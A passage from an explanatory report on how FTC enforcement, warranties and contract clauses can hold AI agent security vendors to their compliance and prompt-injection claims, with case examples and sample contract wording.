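The settlement bars Evolv from misrepresenting its detection and false-alarm rates or any test results. It also lets certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. The right to cancel may be worth more to them than a fine, because Evolv's contracts generally lock customers in for several years.

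#### A certifier that skipped the checks

TRUSTe sold privacy seals that companies displayed on their websites, and promised to recertify those companies every year. The FTC (2015) alleged that TRUSTe failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000, and the order bars it from misrepresenting its certification process or giving other companies the means to misrepresent it, for example through inaccurate model language.

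That second ban affects anyone who supplies compliance text for others to publish. If an agent security vendor writes a paragraph for its customers saying "our AI agents meet ISO 27001" and they publish it, the FTC might hold the vendor responsible for its part. The order also shows that a certifier can face action over its own promises, which is relevant to the accusations against Delve, though Delve denies them.

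These orders bind only the companies they name, but they give other vendors good evidence of what the FTC expects. The FTC protects organizations as well as individuals, since schools bought Evolv's scanners and website owners bought accessiBe's plug-in. But customers can't themselves sue under the FTC Act, and the agency can pursue only a few of the companies that exaggerate.

### Actions in 2026

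No US regulator appears to have brought a case over an agent security vendor's crosswalk. DLA Piper (2026) counted three cases about deceptive AI marketing that the FTC filed between April 2025 and February 2026, against Workado, Growth Cave and Air AI.

The FTC's case against Air AI, which sold conversational AI to small businesses, was mainly about allegedly false promises of earnings and refunds, though the agency also alleged that the company misrepresented how well its services performed. A March 2026 settlement bans the company and its owners from selling business opportunities. The court order includes an $18 million judgment, but they will pay only $50,000 because they can't afford the rest, CFO Dive reports. A buyer who relies on a regulator to recover its losses may get little back.

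The FTC confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to SecurityWeek's *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). Its subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long according to International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), ask for marketing materials and internal documents. Investigators could compare the two to see whether a company told customers something its staff knew to be wrong. The investigation is not an accusation and may end without a case.

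In October, EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* reported that the SEC's enforcement chief, David Woodcock, had told Reuters the agency was examining what AI companies disclose to investors.

As of July 2026, there was no federal guidance specifically on AI agents, according to a Congressional Research Service report that Forkast describes. A draft bill, the AI AGENT Act, would create a registration scheme for agents and make the FTC the main authority for those that serve consumers, but Congress hasn't passed it. The ordinary rules on deceptive advertising already apply to a filter for AI agents, as they do to a weapons scanner, though vendors sometimes take the lack of special rules to mean that the law is unclear.

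### What a contract can add

For most buyers, the contract matters more than any of these agencies. A written promise about a product is legally a warranty, and a buyer who has one only needs to prove that the product didn't do what the contract says, not that the vendor lied.

A crosswalk on a website may not count as a warranty. Software contracts usually contain an "entire agreement" clause, which excludes earlier statements, including sales pages and emails, from the deal. Many also disclaim every warranty they don't list. The buyer can avoid both problems by attaching the mapping to the contract and stating that the vendor warrants it. Attaching the mapping doesn't make vague rows more precise, though, so it's better to rewrite the rows that matter. The wording below is invented.

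| What the mapping says | What the vendor could warrant | How the buyer would check |
|---|---|---|
| "Implements" CC6.2, on authorising users | The gateway gives an agent no credentials until a named administrator approves them | Request credentials without approval |
| "Full" coverage of goal hijacking | With the settings in Schedule A, fewer than 1% of attempts in the agreed test end in an unauthorised order | Rerun the test, with some new attacks |
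| "Supports" central logging | The gateway sends a record of every tool call to the customer's log system within five minutes | Compare a day of agent activity with the log |

No vendor can honestly promise to stop every prompt injection, so the second row commits the vendor only to a result on a test that both sides have agreed on. The buyer keeps the risk from attacks outside that test. Vendors should find the first and third rows easier to accept, because those depend on ordinary software that the vendor controls.

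A **notice of changes** clause keeps the warranty applicable to the product the buyer is using. The contract can require the vendor to give, say, 30 days' notice before it replaces the model behind a filter, removes a feature that the mapping mentions or changes a default setting. The clause should allow notice after urgent security fixes, which can't wait 30 days. The vendor should also have to report quickly if it loses a certificate, gets a qualified audit opinion or learns that its auditor's work is in doubt, a requirement that would have helped LiteLLM's customers.

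The right to test needs its own clause, because many standard terms forbid customers to attack a hosted service or publish what they find. A vendor can fairly set some limits, since a careless test could disrupt other customers. It can insist on a separate test copy, a few days' warning, and time to fix a flaw before anyone discloses it. The buyer should resist a ban on sharing results with its own auditors, insurers or outside testers.

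The contract may also limit what a buyer can recover. Suppose a gateway costs $60,000 a year and the contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees, which is common. If the gateway fails to hold a payment as promised and the buyer loses $2 million, the buyer can recover at most 3% of the loss. A buyer may be able to negotiate a higher cap for breaches of the security warranties, probably at a higher price. A right to cancel and recover unused fees is easier to negotiate and doesn't require proving a loss. The schools in the Evolv case got a similar right only through a federal agency.

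A small company often can't change a large vendor's terms, but it can ask the vendor to confirm two or three important claims in the order form, which sales staff may have more freedom to edit than the main contract. If the vendor refuses to confirm in writing a claim it makes prominently on its website, the buyer has reason to give the website less weight. The buyer should resolve this before signing, because a company that spots an error in a mapping and buys anyway may have trouble arguing later that the error misled it.

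### Where the law requires an audit

So far, these laws punish false claims or enforce promises, but they don't require vendors to have their claims checked beforehand. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028.

The law doesn't apply to most agent security vendors, because they don't develop such models. A start-up that sells a gateway usually relies on another company's model or on a small classifier of its own, and neither makes it a large frontier developer. Selling to a company the law covers wouldn't change that.

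The audits may still help the vendor's customers a little. If an agent runs on a model from one of the large developers, the buyer will have reason to ask what the auditor found at that developer. Those findings won't cover the gateway or the buyer's own settings.
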